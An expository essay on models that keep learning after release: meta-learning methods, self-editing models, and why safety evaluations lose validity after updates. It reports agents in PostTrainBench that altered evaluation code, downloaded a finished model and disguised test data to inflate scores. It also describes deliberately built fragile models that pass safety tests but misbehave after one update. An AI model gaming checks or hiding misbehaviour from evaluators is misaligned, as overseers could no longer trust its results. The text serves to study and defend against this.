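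It is normal to give an engineer or an agent permission to train models or to deploy them. People who grant permission to train usually assume that the result is only a candidate. An engineer might train dozens of models in a week, most of which will never be used. Permission to deploy is usually granted on the assumption that somebody has already examined the release. An agent that handles routine releases needs this permission, and it can undo a faulty release by restoring the previous version.

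An agent that holds both permissions can release a candidate model to users without any review. The manager who granted the first permission expected a review later, and the manager who granted the second assumed one had already happened, so neither takes place. The agent stays within both permissions, but nobody has approved the new model. Accounting departments guard against a similar problem by not letting the same employee enter an invoice and approve its payment.

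The gap is wider when several systems share a checkpoint. The person who requests a fix to the kelp translator can reasonably accept changes to the translator, but may have no authority over a personnel system that runs on the same model. The owners of that system may not know that anyone has requested a fix. Irregular therefore recommends separate controls on whether changing the model is within the scope of the task and on how the organisation evaluates and approves the resulting model.

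The approver also needs evidence from a source other than the agent. In PostTrainBench, agents were explicitly told to train a model, but some took shortcuts. *ImportAI 449* describes one agent that altered the evaluation software to inflate its scores and another that downloaded a finished assistant instead of training the raw model. More capable agents were better at finding such shortcuts. Some put test questions into the training data and disguised them with superficial changes, such as new function names. In each case, the agent's test scores alone would have misled an approver.

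Removing the training software would not be enough either, because an agent that can write to the weights can change a model without training it. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, discusses a paper in which GPT-6 Astra directly edited about 130,000 of the 0.8 billion weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, or 0.016%. The edit corrected a fault that had trapped the model in loops of reasoning, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Critics objected that the agent had used code to follow the same steps as a human researcher, and had not understood the weights just by reading them. This is a fair objection to the paper's larger claims, but it doesn't affect access control. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) extends the idea to models that edit themselves, and also tests them on a damaged copy of their own weights. A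 rule that covers only "training" would miss these edits, so the restriction has to cover writing weights by any method and choosing which weights the server loads.

Cursor also connects training directly to deployment, several times a day, but people at the company decided on the connection in advance, wrote the reward and chose the tests that a new checkpoint must pass. They approved the procedure but don't approve each change in behaviour it produces. For example, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions. Nobody at Cursor had decided that it should, and staff found out only when they saw the editing rate change.

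## Training the learning process itself

aTTT's designers decided by hand how often the agent should update, on which text, and how little weight to give a repeated phrase. Cursor's staff also wrote Composer's reward by hand. Developers can instead leave such choices to training. An outer loop tries ways of learning on many tasks and keeps whatever produces the best model after learning. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

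### Starting weights that learn quickly

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that have a low loss. Meta-learning looks for weights that will have a low loss after an update:

min_θ E_D[L_outer(U(θ, D))]

Here D is the data the system receives in one task, U(θ, D) is the weights the inner loop produces by training on D from θ, and E_D is the average over tasks. If the inner loop takes a single gradient step of size α, then U(θ, D) = θ − α∇L_inner(θ; D). If U returns θ unchanged, the formula describes ordinary training.

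*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced the best-known version, MAML, in which the outer loop trains only the starting weights, θ. For each task in a batch, MAML takes a gradient step from θ on a few examples and measures the updated weights' loss on fresh examples from the same task. It then moves θ in the direction that would have reduced these later losses and discards the updated weights.

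The best weights to start learning from can perform poorly without further training. Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and its loss is ½θ² on task A and 4.5(θ − 10)² on task B. If the model will never be updated, the best weight is θ = 9, which gives the lowest total loss. With an inner step size of 0.1, MAML would instead give θ = 1, which minimizes the total loss after one update on each task.

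| Starting weight | Total loss before updating | Total loss after one step on each task |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 | 32.85 |
| 1 | 365 | 4.05 |

One inner-loop step removes 90% of the error on task B but only 10% on task A, so it is better to start near A's solution and use the inner loop to reduce the error on B. Comparing the two starting points without updating them would lead to the wrong choice.

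For a single weight, the outer gradient is L_outer′(θ′) × (1 − αL_inner″(θ)), where θ′ is the weight after the step. The second factor is the share of a change in θ that remains after the inner step, here 0.9 for task A and 0.1 for task B. Calculating it requires differentiating through a gradient, which takes a lot of computation in a large network. When Finn and colleagues left this factor out, the network's computations ran about a third faster and accuracy on images hardly changed. In the two-task example, leaving it out would give a much worse result, with θ = 5 and a total loss of 11.25.

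Finn and colleagues' simplest experiment used sine waves of varying height and phase. After meta-training, a small network could fit a new wave from five points, and could predict the other half of the range even when all five lay in one half. A network trained normally on the same waves could not adapt with so few points, because different waves had contradictory outputs for the same input. On MiniImagenet, where a model must tell apart five new kinds of object after seeing one picture of each, the meta-trained model reached 48.7% accuracy, compared with 28.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. Simulated robots learned to run in a new direction after one gradient step.

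The sine-wave network also kept improving when it took more steps than the single one it had trained for. This is useful, but the outer loop had never scored the network's behaviour on those extra steps.

The outer loop can also train the step size α, as it does in the delta-rule layers already deployed. In test-time training layers, the outer loop also helps determine the inner loss. Hope's self-modifying module generates its own targets.

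### Models that write their own training data

In all these cases the inner loop trains on data in the form it arrives. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rewrite the data first. They call the method SEAL and the text the model writes for its own training a self-edit.

Suppose a passage says that a tunnel replaced a ferry in 1908. The model reads the passage and lists implications, such as "before 1908, people crossed by ferry". SEAL fine-tunes an adapter on this list, called a self-edit, then tests the updated model on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The score is the outer reward. Gradients cannot pass through generated text, so SEAL treats the self-edit as a reinforcement learning action. It tries several self-edits for each passage on separate copies of the model, keeps the one that led to the best score,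 and fine-tunes the model to write more like it.

Zweiger and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage, after learning either one passage or 200 at once.

| Text used for fine-tuning | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
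| Passage and the model's implications, before outer training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL, after outer training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. After two rounds of outer training, the model's notes were as good as those from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. A smaller benefit remained with 200 passages, which the outer loop had not trained on.

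In a second experiment, the self-edit contained training settings instead of sentences. A small Llama model worked on visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. It chose the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, how to vary the example grids, and whether to compute the loss on every token or only on the answer. After outer training, 72.5% of self-edits (29 of 40) led to a correct answer, up from 20%. The test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, and the researchers had chosen puzzles they knew this kind of training could solve. A human-designed configuration solved all eight.

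SEAL is slow to train because each reward requires fine-tuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. When Zweiger and colleagues gave the model one passage after another, its scores on the earlier passages gradually fell. The outer reward did not penalise this forgetting, and they suggest adding a penalty for it. The reward does not penalise other side effects either. If two self-edits lead to equally good answers but one also makes the model less careful about medical questions, both get the same reward.

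### A learned update rule

SEAL's model chooses the text it trains on, but programmers still decide how training turns that text into new weights. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), defines a self-edit much more broadly, as any executable procedure for changing the system, but in practice it also lets the model choose only data and settings.

Research on learning the update rule itself has advanced furthest in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement-learning agents usually predict quantities that people have defined, such as the total reward expected after an action. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a forerunner from 2020, instead aimed to learn both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions.

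DiscoRL, from Google DeepMind, scales this up. As Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, describe it, the loss function is itself a neural network, the meta-network. It receives an agent's predictions and rewards, and its output defines the loss that the agent's weights should reduce. Some of the predictions have no meaning assigned in advance. The process runs as follows:

1. The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first it is a random learning rule.
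2. A large population of agents, each in its own environment, learns by this shared rule.
3. The outer loop measures how well the agents perform and calculates how to change the meta-network so that agents trained by it would perform better.
4. After many repetitions, the researchers fix the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

Researchers first discovered a learning rule on 57 Atari games, then used it unchanged to train agents in two families of environments not used to discover it. They discovered a second rule on 103 environments. On several difficult benchmarks, the discovered rules beat or came close to the best human-designed rules, and rules discovered on more varied environments worked better. The agents also made predictions whose meaning the researchers had not defined, and these turned out to carry information about coming events, such as large rewards.

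Unlike MAML, DiscoRL gives its users a learning algorithm rather than a model. Anyone can download the meta-network and train an agent with it, but they cannot read the inner objective as they could read a squared error, because it exists only as the meta-network's output. So far Oh and colleagues have applied it to agents that play games and act in simulated worlds. These environments have clear rewards and take little compute to run many times.

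### Deciding whether to train at all

Not every question is worth an update. Published in October 2026, Lu and Kankanhalli (2026), in *Agentic-TTT*, trained a language model to decide when to change its weights, and by which method. The model receives a stream of questions and documents. For each one it can take up to six actions, chosen from four kinds:

- file the material in a named pool for later training;
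- train an adapter on a pool, using one of five existing methods, which include SEAL and majority-vote reinforcement learning;
- load an adapter that it trained earlier;
- answer the question, with or without an adapter.

The main weights stay frozen, but pools and adapters persist, so a decision about one question changes the options for later ones. An action sequence τ earns

R(τ) = ΔU − λΔC

where ΔU is the improvement over the frozen model's answer, ΔC is the extra computation and λ sets its price. There is also a small penalty for invalid actions. At first the model hardly ever produced a valid sequence, so training began with hints that named the right action. The researchers kept the cases where the model followed the hint, deleted the hints, and fine-tuned the model on the rest of the record. Reinforcement learning then compared eight attempts at each question from the same starting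 state.

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate on 176 test questions from 25.6% to 51.0%. Telling the model about the same options without training it gave 27.1%, and using majority-vote training wherever possible gave 33.5%. Over three runs, the trained policy corrected 141 wrong answers and made 7 right answers wrong. It answered 100 questions by reloading an adapter it already had, which helped 61 times and hurt once.

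Penalizing computation made the policy more selective about when to train itself. As the penalty weight λ rose from 0 to 0.4, the share of questions it answered without any adapter grew from 11.8% to 39.8%. The answers were slightly better with a moderate penalty than with none, so the policy trained without a penalty had probably been training itself too often.

These gains depend heavily on the choice of questions. Lu and Kankanhalli deliberately built the test so that updating helps in about 65% of cases. Under their reference method, only 7% of the problems in a standard mathematics set showed a large enough gain from updating. With Llama-3.1-8B in place of Qwen, the trained policy lowered the scores on mathematics and code. Training also never exposed the policy to a pool or an adapter degraded by its own earlier mistakes, as deployment would, because the training stream always advanced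 using the annotated correct actions.

The policy also loses its source of feedback after training. Automatic checkers scored every answer during training, but in ordinary use there are no known correct answers to check against, so the policy has to rely on the signs that accompanied successful updates earlier.

### Inner alignment without a reward signal

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, based a definition of inner alignment on this situation in *What is inner alignment?*. The definition starts from RL², the method in which the outer loop trains a network to adapt through its hidden state. The network makes several attempts at each of a series of new tasks and keeps its memory between attempts. It receives rewards during these attempts, so it can infer what the current task requires.

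In Leike's variant, rewardless meta-reinforcement learning, the network receives observations but no rewards during a task. After the last attempt, the outer loop adds up the rewards and uses the total to adjust the network's weights. To do well on new tasks, the network has to learn which observations tend to go with reward and use them to choose its actions. In effect, it has to learn an internal estimate of the reward function. The network is inner misaligned if that estimate doesn't match the desired reward function on the tasks it encounters in deployment.

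The simplest example is a row of slot machines. Pulling a lever displays a list of numbers, o, and the hidden reward is a fixed function of them, r = f(o). A network trained on many such machines can learn to approximate f and use the approximation to choose levers. If the network is later used on machines that display numbers outside the range seen in training, the approximation may be badly wrong. The network would still explore the levers and settle on the one it rates highest, but its ratings would be based on the inaccurate approximation.

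This differs from a loss of skill. In a maze experiment by Koch, Langosco and colleagues that Leike discusses, a policy learned to reach a yellow gem. When the researchers then offered it a yellow star and a red gem, it consistently went to the star and navigated there competently. Leike concedes that the policy could not have learned from its training whether colour or shape mattered.

The definition improves on the 2019 account of mesa-objectives by specifying what an objective has to be compared with, and on which tasks. It is still hard to apply, because a network that just moves towards yellow things might not represent any reward. The maze policy, which did not need to learn anything new inside a maze, is therefore a doubtful case. Agentic-TTT fits the definition better, because its policy must judge without a score whether an update is worthwhile.

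Leike proposes reducing the problem to one that developers face anyway. If they have a reward function they trust on the new tasks, they can retrain the network on them. They would also need to detect when the tasks have changed and, in high-stakes settings, keep the network from taking dangerous actions until the retraining is done. Leike adds that the network can itself cause the tasks to change. For instance, a game-playing model that drives away polite users may be left with users who prefer games whose rules it misreads.

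The proposal is sound but incomplete, because it leaves the most difficult part to the trusted reward function. It also assumes that retraining can keep up, but an agent that updates itself in the middle of a task may have new weights and face new tasks before anyone has measured either.

### A step size that worked in training

A calculation with one weight shows how an inner loop can run exactly as written and still make the result worse. The inner loss is ½(θ − a)², and the outer loss is ½(θ′ − b)², where θ′ is the weight after one inner step. For example, b could be the true temperature of a room, measured from some reference point, and a could be the reading on a thermometer. The inner loop has access only to the reading. The weight starts at θ = 0, and the outer loop trains the step size α.

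The inner gradient is θ − a, so one step from zero gives

θ′ = 0 − α(0 − a) = αa

In training, b is either 1 or −1 and the thermometer is accurate, so a = b. The outer loss is then ½(αb − b)² = ½(1 − α)², which reaches its minimum of zero at α = 1. The outer loop therefore learns to rely completely on the reading, which is correct for the training data.

In use, the thermometer reads 3 too high, so a = b + 3. The inner loop moves the weight to b + 3, and the outer loss is ½ × 3² = 4.5. A system frozen at θ = 0 would have a loss of ½b² = 0.5, so adapting makes the loss nine times larger.

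If the thermometer had instead been unreliable in training, with random errors of mean zero and variance 1, the expected outer loss would have been ½[(1 − α)² + α²], which is lowest at α = 0.5. The table compares the three systems, averaged over b = 1 and b = −1.

| System | Outer loss, accurate reading | Outer loss, reading 3 too high |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen at θ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| α = 1, trained on accurate readings | 0 | 4.5 |
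| α = 0.5, trained on noisy readings | 0.125 | 1.25 |

Training on imperfect signals makes the learner more cautious. This cuts the damage from inaccurate readings by almost three quarters, but makes the learner perform slightly worse when the reading is accurate. It does not compensate for errors larger than those accounted for in the outer loop.

Watching the inner loss would not help either. After the update at α = 1, the weight matches the reading perfectly, so the inner loss is zero in both training and use. Only a separate measurement of b would reveal the fault.

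Freezing gives the lower loss here because the true value stays close to the starting weight. With α = 1, an error of size s in the signal produces a loss of ½s², whereas freezing produces a loss of ½b². If b moved to 10 while the thermometer still read 3 too high, the adaptive system's loss would stay at 4.5 and the frozen one's would be 50. Updating is worthwhile when the true value has moved by more than the signal's error, but the inner loop can't distinguish a real change from an error in the signal.

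### Is a written objective safer than a learned one?

Both objectives were visible in the thermometer example. Some alignment researchers have nevertheless recommended writing inner optimisers by hand, as a precaution against ones that training might produce by itself. They rely on a 2019 argument that training is less likely to produce an optimiser if the network already contains one.

Engineers were already designing such networks for other reasons. A convex optimisation layer, for example, passes a small problem to a standard solver, returns the solution to the network, and lets gradients flow back through it so that training can adjust the problem. Robotics researchers have used such layers to calculate the forces between touching objects, then used a second optimiser with the resulting physics model to choose a robot's actions. A language system with 110 million parameters and a built-in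 solver slightly outperformed a plain model three times its size. Results like these also lend some support to the 2019 argument that learned optimisers would be useful enough to appear without anyone designing them. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gives the older example of the best programs for Go, chess and shogi, which combined a hand-written tree search with learned judgements about positions.

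One objection to hard-coding the search is that the danger comes from a wrong objective, which a hand-written search can pursue as well as a learned one can. Defenders answer that hard-coding serves first to prevent a hidden optimiser, and that it also lets programmers know where the objective is. They can then examine it, constrain its form, or fit it directly to a goal they want. In an ordinary network, they would first have to find out which of billions of weights represent it. Even so, if the network has learned any part of the objective, the objective may be wrong outside the training data. A hand-written search also doesn't rule out a second, learned one, since the trained network that evaluates positions could in principle contain its own search.

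The inner objective is easier to inspect in some systems than in others. MAML's inner loss is a formula, and so is the loss in a test-time training layer, although learned matrices determine which features that loss measures. SEAL's formula is ordinary next-word prediction, which reveals little, but a person can read the self-edits. DiscoRL's inner objective has a definite place in the code, but it is a neural network. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished mesa-optimisation from meta-optimisation, in which a system has the task of producing an optimiser. DiscoRL is deliberate meta-optimisation, but its inner objective is about as hard to read as a mesa-optimiser's.

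A more basic difficulty is that an objective can be readable and fully achieved and still not determine what the system does. Suppose the inner loop brings θ′ exactly to a, as before, but the system's action is gθ′, where g is another weight that the outer loop trains. If the outer loop rewards actions equal to −a, it will set g = −1. The inner loop still brings θ close to a, as the code instructs, but the closer it gets, the closer the action gets to −a. Real systems can reinterpret the inner loop's result in far more ways than a single weight allows. In a test-time training layer, everything downstream of the fast weights is trained to use them in whatever way improves the final prediction.

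A written inner objective is therefore easier to debug than a learned one, and is the better choice when the two are otherwise equal. They seldom are, because developers usually write an inner loop down to make it more powerful, either by letting it change real weights or by letting its changes last. An ordinary transformer that fits a misleading pattern in its context loses the fit by the next conversation, but Agentic-TTT stores an adapter trained on the same pattern in a library, with a description, so that it can use the adapter again on similar questions.

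## What testing can establish about a model that will be updated

If a model keeps learning after release, evaluators test one set of weights, M, but users interact with later versions, M′, M″ and so on. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this problem using CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users.

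Suppose evaluators confirm before release that CodeBot refuses to write malware. Some programmers then object to its refusals, saying they need the code for authorised security testing. Most of them are telling the truth, so giving in usually pleases them, and training on user satisfaction slowly makes CodeBot more likely to give in. Six months later, the evaluators' report describes a version of the model that is no longer in use, even though nobody attacked it.

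The Initiative compares this loss of validity to a half-life, which is a little misleading because radioactive material decays at a steady rate, whereas the effects of updates can range from unimportant to large. It also matters whether the updates last, as Composer's do, or disappear after each task, as aTTT's do.

Repeating the evaluation after every update would help, but it is expensive. The results can also become misleading if the test conversations end up in the training data, because the model may then learn to pass the tests instead of learning to be safe.

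In one sense, a learning system is still a fixed function, whose input is everything it has learned from since its release as well as the latest prompt. An evaluator could in principle test it on every possible history, but 20 different updates can arrive in more than two billion billion orders. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on models that learn through their weights, concludes that verifying such a system has no clear stopping point.

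### Safety training no longer comes last

Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and if its weights are then fixed, no later training can undo this. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post from June 2026, calls this the last-mover advantage. When a system learns in deployment, its most recent training uses data from its work, which nobody selected with safety in mind. That training might change the system's goals, but it can weaken existing safeguards even if the goals stay the same.

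As a safeguard, developers can filter dangerous material, such as weapons research, out of a model's training data. A model with fixed weights can still read such material in its context, but only a limited amount. A model that keeps learning could take in all of it over several months. Filtering what that model learns would help less than filtering a complete dataset, because a malicious user could supply the material in small pieces that each look harmless.

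Behavioural audits also become less informative. Automated tools can now put a model through thousands of test scenarios before release, but after months of work an agent acts partly on what it has learned. Evaluators would have to reproduce that experience to see how the agent behaves. They could invent a memory of the same size, but the chains of cause and effect in real work would be hard to imitate. The post is more optimistic about agents that store their lessons as text and can change only within limits.

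Chan notes in a 2026 conference talk, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, that many evaluation and alignment techniques assume a single, static base model. But safety training may not have to come last to be useful. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that models resisted adversarial prompts better if safety interventions began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining than if they began at the start or were never used. Introducing them earlier also produced a clearer internal distinction between harmful and safe content. This is encouraging, although resisting a hostile prompt is not the same as keeping a behaviour through further training.

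### The same answers, different gradients

A model's behaviour may change after it is tested. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that even a complete record of a model's present behaviour would not determine how it behaves after one gradient step.

A simple example is a network with two weights, f(x) = w₂w₁x. In one version both weights are 1, and in another w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 10. Both versions return their input unchanged, so no input can distinguish them. Each version then takes one gradient step toward outputting 2 when x = 1, with half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.01. The error is 1 − 2 = −1, so the gradient for each weight is minus the other weight. The step therefore adds 0.01w₂ to w₁ and 0.01w₁ to w₂.

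| Weights (w₁, w₂) before | Output before | Weights after | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1.01, 1.01) | 1.02 |
| (0.1, 10) | 1 | (0.2, 10.001) | 2.00 |

The second network's output changes about fifty times as much, because its large weight produces a big change in the small one and then multiplies that change.

Both outputs at least moved towards the target. When networks take two inputs, the same kind of difference can change an answer unrelated to the training example. For example, suppose two networks both add a pair of numbers, x₁ and x₂. The first has hidden units p = x₁ and q = x₂ and outputs p + q. The second has p = 10x₁ − 20x₂ and q = x₂, and outputs 0.1p + 3q, which also equals x₁ + x₂. Each takes one step of size 0.01 towards outputting 2 for the input (1, 0).

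| Network | Output for (1, 0), before and after | Output for (0, 1), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 → 1.03 | 1 → 1 |
| Second | 1 → 2.09 | 1 → −1 |

The step raises the second network's output weight on p from 0.1 to 0.2. For the input (0, 1), which the training example did not involve, p is −20, so p's contribution to the output falls from −2 to −4.

### The theorem

Bakman and colleagues begin with a set O of undesirable pairs (x, y), where y is an output that the model must not give for the input x. A model f with weights θ is statically aligned if it avoids them all:

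f_θ(x) ≠ y for every (x, y) in O

Post-update robustness also depends on the update data, V. The model is robust if, for every step size α ≥ 0, the model with weights

θ − α∇L(θ; V)

still avoids every pair in O. This is a minimal requirement, because it covers a single step and real training takes many.

In the adding example, let O contain one pair, the input (0, 1) with the output −1. Both networks are then statically aligned, but only the first is robust to this update, because no step size changes its answer for (0, 1).

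The theorem generalises this contrast to any non-empty O and V, apart from some special cases, such as an update on which the network makes no errors. It shows that static alignment does not imply post-update robustness, and that no black-box evaluation (one that uses only inputs and outputs) can certify this robustness, even with unlimited queries.

The proof starts from a robust network and writes its last linear layer as a product of two matrices, W₂W₁. It then inserts an invertible matrix A and its inverse:

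W₂A⁻¹·AW₁ = W₂W₁

The new network stores W₂A⁻¹ and AW₁ as its weights. It computes exactly the same function as before, but its gradients are different. After one step of size η on the squared error, its output for a chosen input x₀ is

f(x₀) − η[x̄ᵀW₁ᵀKW₁x₀ + (x̄ᵀx₀)W₂K⁻¹W₂ᵀ] + η²c

Here K = AᵀA, x̄ is the sum of the update's inputs, each multiplied by the network's error on it, and c does not depend on A. The choice of A therefore affects the output after the step but not before it. Bakman and colleagues show that for any output, including a forbidden one, some A makes the network produce it after the step. The second adding network is the first with A = [[10, −20], [0, 1]]. The term in brackets is then 200, so the output changes by −0.01 × 200 = −2.

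This requires at least two hidden units. In the two-weight network with w₁w₂ = 1, the output after the step is 1.0001 + 0.01(w₁² + w₂²), which is at least 1.0201 and has no upper limit.

A second theorem shows that if the hidden layer has more than K + 1 units, one update can switch on K chosen forbidden outputs at once, again apart from special cases. The capacity for hidden misbehaviour can therefore grow in proportion to the layer's width.

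The proof covers a simple network in which only the last two matrices change, but large models also contain products of two matrices, such as LoRA adapters. Someone could enlarge one of an adapter's matrices and shrink the other by the same factor without changing any of the model's answers, and the adapter would then learn differently from the next example.

### Language models that change after one step

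To find out whether language models can hide misbehaviour in this way, Bakman and colleagues trained fragile versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, meant to behave well at first and badly after one update. The update used 32 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, with a step size of 0.0001.

The tests measured refusals with harmful requests, honesty with trivia questions, and privacy with facts about fictitious authors that the model was supposed to have forgotten. The results for Llama are below.

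| Test | Ordinary model, before and after | Fragile model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests (AdvBench) | 97.5% → 97.3% | 95.4% → 8.5% |
| Correct trivia answers (TriviaQA) | 58.8% → 58.2% | 54.9% → 6.2% |
| Score for revealing forgotten facts (0 to 1) | 0 → 0 | 0 → 1 |

Mistral's results were similar. The fragile models had learned to give wrong answers on purpose, so their loss of honesty was not just confusion. They also passed the safety tests before the update, even though the test questions were not used in their training.

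The effect depended on the update. Other Alpaca examples reduced the fragile Llama's safe responses to 9.4%, and Dolly, a different set of general instructions, reduced them to 22.3%. But after a step on school mathematics problems, 92.3% of the responses were still safe. An evaluator who tried only the mathematics update would have concluded that the model was robust.

That result also depended on the step size. Bakman and colleagues built another fragile Llama for steps ten times larger, and training it on the mathematics problems was enough to raise its average AdvBench rating from 1.0 to 4.9, on a scale from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful). They could not build a working fragile model for steps ten times smaller than the original. Their attempts already failed the safety tests before the update, and the update barely changed them.

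Bakman and colleagues also measured how many random sequences Llama could memorise and reveal only after an update. They counted a sequence if the model gave it a probability of at most 0.1 before the update and at least 0.9 afterwards. As the width of the LoRA adapter grew from 2 to 16, the largest number of sequences the model could hide grew roughly in proportion. They describe this as growth with model scale, but they varied the number of trainable weights in one three-billion-parameter model, so the experiment does not show that a larger language model hides more.

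### Does ordinary training produce fragile models?

The theorem proves that fragile models exist, and the experiments show that people can build them. Neither shows that ordinary training produces them, and Bakman and colleagues do not claim that it does. Their tests of ordinary models are some evidence that it doesn't, since most of the models' scores hardly changed after one step. However, Mistral's share of safe responses on AdvBench fell from 85.2% to 78.6% after the mathematics update.

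The two-weight network suggests one reason extreme fragility might be rare. When the steps are very small, training adds the same amount to w₁² as to w₂², so their difference stays constant. A network that starts with two small positive weights of similar size will therefore end up near (1, 1), not (0.1, 10). Large language models are much more complicated, and this calculation cannot rule out other kinds of fragility in them.

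The experiments also don't fully match the theorem, because the fragile language models do not compute exactly the same function as the ordinary ones. Enough questions might therefore reveal a difference before any update. Bakman and colleagues reply that whoever builds a fragile model can train it to pass any fixed benchmark. This is convincing for published benchmarks but less so for questions an evaluator keeps secret.

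The result therefore matters most to operators who download a model from someone they have no reason to trust and then train it further. A developer who controlled the whole training run is more likely to face the milder fragility of ordinary models. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, found in May that test-time updates on the user's request alone could weaken refusals in smaller models, even without an attacker, while larger models barely changed.

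Longer training on harmless data has a clearer effect. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used five ordinary datasets and 200 training steps. In 84 of the versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

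Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. After adapter training on general or coding instructions, it complied with 34% to 59%, but after adapter training on mathematics or medical questions, it complied with at most 1.4%. When Cao and colleagues trained all its weights on the instruction data, it complied with 54% to 84%, although none of the datasets contained anything that encouraged it to help with crimes.

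### Testing a copy after a trial update

The theorem limits what an evaluator can learn by questioning a model before its update. The evaluator can still copy the model, update the copy and question that. A trial update would have revealed the Llama model's fragility immediately, if the training data had been more like Alpaca than like a mathematics textbook.

Choosing realistic trials is therefore the main difficulty, and Cao and colleagues' results show how much outcomes can vary. Training on mathematics problems left refusals largely intact in seven of their eight models, but raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in the eighth, OLMo-2-13B. Three runs that differed only in their random seed typically differed by five points in harmful compliance, and in one case by 26. One successful trial is thus weak evidence about the next run, and even weaker evidence about a year of updates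 on data that does not exist yet.

When the actual update is ready, the operator no longer has to guess. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of requests, which reveals regressions, and on a fresh set, which shows how the system handles new conditions. It measures drift between versions t and t + 1 as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

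where g gives the type of outcome for a request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. Suppose an update to CodeBot turns 15 refusals into answers and 15 answers into refusals, out of 1,000 requests. The refusal rate stays the same, but D is 0.03, and the operator has 30 requests to inspect. Some of the changes may be improvements. D cannot detect a correct answer that has become a wrong one, because both count as answering, so *RADE* pairs it with separate tests of correctness.

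Two samples from an unchanged language model can differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore first compares a model with itself to show how much apparent drift is noise. It then measures the instrument's sensitivity to drift of known strength. To create that drift, the researchers fine-tuned two models on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. Some of the drift affected only particular dimensions of behaviour, so a single overall score would have missed it.

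Testers can isolate the effect of a single update in a system that updates as it works. In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026), researchers copied a model's weights and attention cache just before it processed a passage of its own text. Both copies processed the passage, but only one kept the resulting update, so any later difference between them came from that update. An update could improve the model's predictions for the passage it came from but worsen them for the next piece of real text.

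These tests work best when updates arrive in batches that can wait for approval. An agent that changes its weights every five steps would have to pause for each test. Otherwise, its operator would have to rely on trials and on limits to how far the agent can drift.

### Reading the weights and the update rule

An evaluator with access to the weights can predict a small update's effects without making it. To a first approximation, the new output for a test input x₀ is

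f(x₀) − α∇f(x₀)·∇L(V)

The product is large when the update will change weights that the answer to x₀ depends on. For the second adding network and the input (0, 1), the product is 200, so a step of 0.01 should lower the output by 2, and it does. For the first network, the product is zero. The two networks give identical answers, but we can tell from their gradients that the second is fragile.

The evaluator can also use this prediction to identify which examples are responsible for a bad change, because the loss gradient is a sum over the examples in the update. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that the examples with the largest gradients did the most damage to safety during fine-tuning, while those with moderate gradients taught the new task with little harm to safety. This suggests inspecting high-gradient examples before training on them.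 However, an example can also have a large gradient because it contains important information the model has not yet learned, so a large gradient alone does not mean an example is harmful.

The approximation is reliable only for small steps, and it covers only the test inputs that the evaluator thought of. The gradients change over a run of hundreds of steps, so the evaluator would have to repeat the calculation or train a copy of the model.

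Testers also need to examine the update rule. Some optimisers move every weight by roughly the same amount, however large its gradient. If a step moves each weight in the two-weight network by 0.01, the (1, 1) version still ends at 1.02, but the (0.1, 10) version ends at 1.10 instead of 2.00. The same checkpoint can therefore be much more fragile under one rule than under another, so a safety report is incomplete unless it states the rule.

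Someone with access to the weights can also remove the trap used in the proof. Multiplying W₂ and W₁ together and storing the result as one matrix eliminates A without changing any output. This fix might not repair the fragile language models, because Bakman and colleagues did not build them by inserting such a matrix.

### Tracking a feature through training

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes monitoring the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour. If researchers knew which 50 features of a network made it refuse harmful requests, a program could check those features after every batch of updates. This would take fewer resources than asking thousands of questions and might detect damage before the behaviour changed. The initiative acknowledges that mature tools for following features through training do not yet exist.

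Cao and colleagues' experiments show that this idea is promising but can easily mislead. Before fine-tuning each model, the researchers trained probes on its activations. A probe is a simple formula that turns activations into a score, in this case for how harmful a request is. They then applied the probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions.

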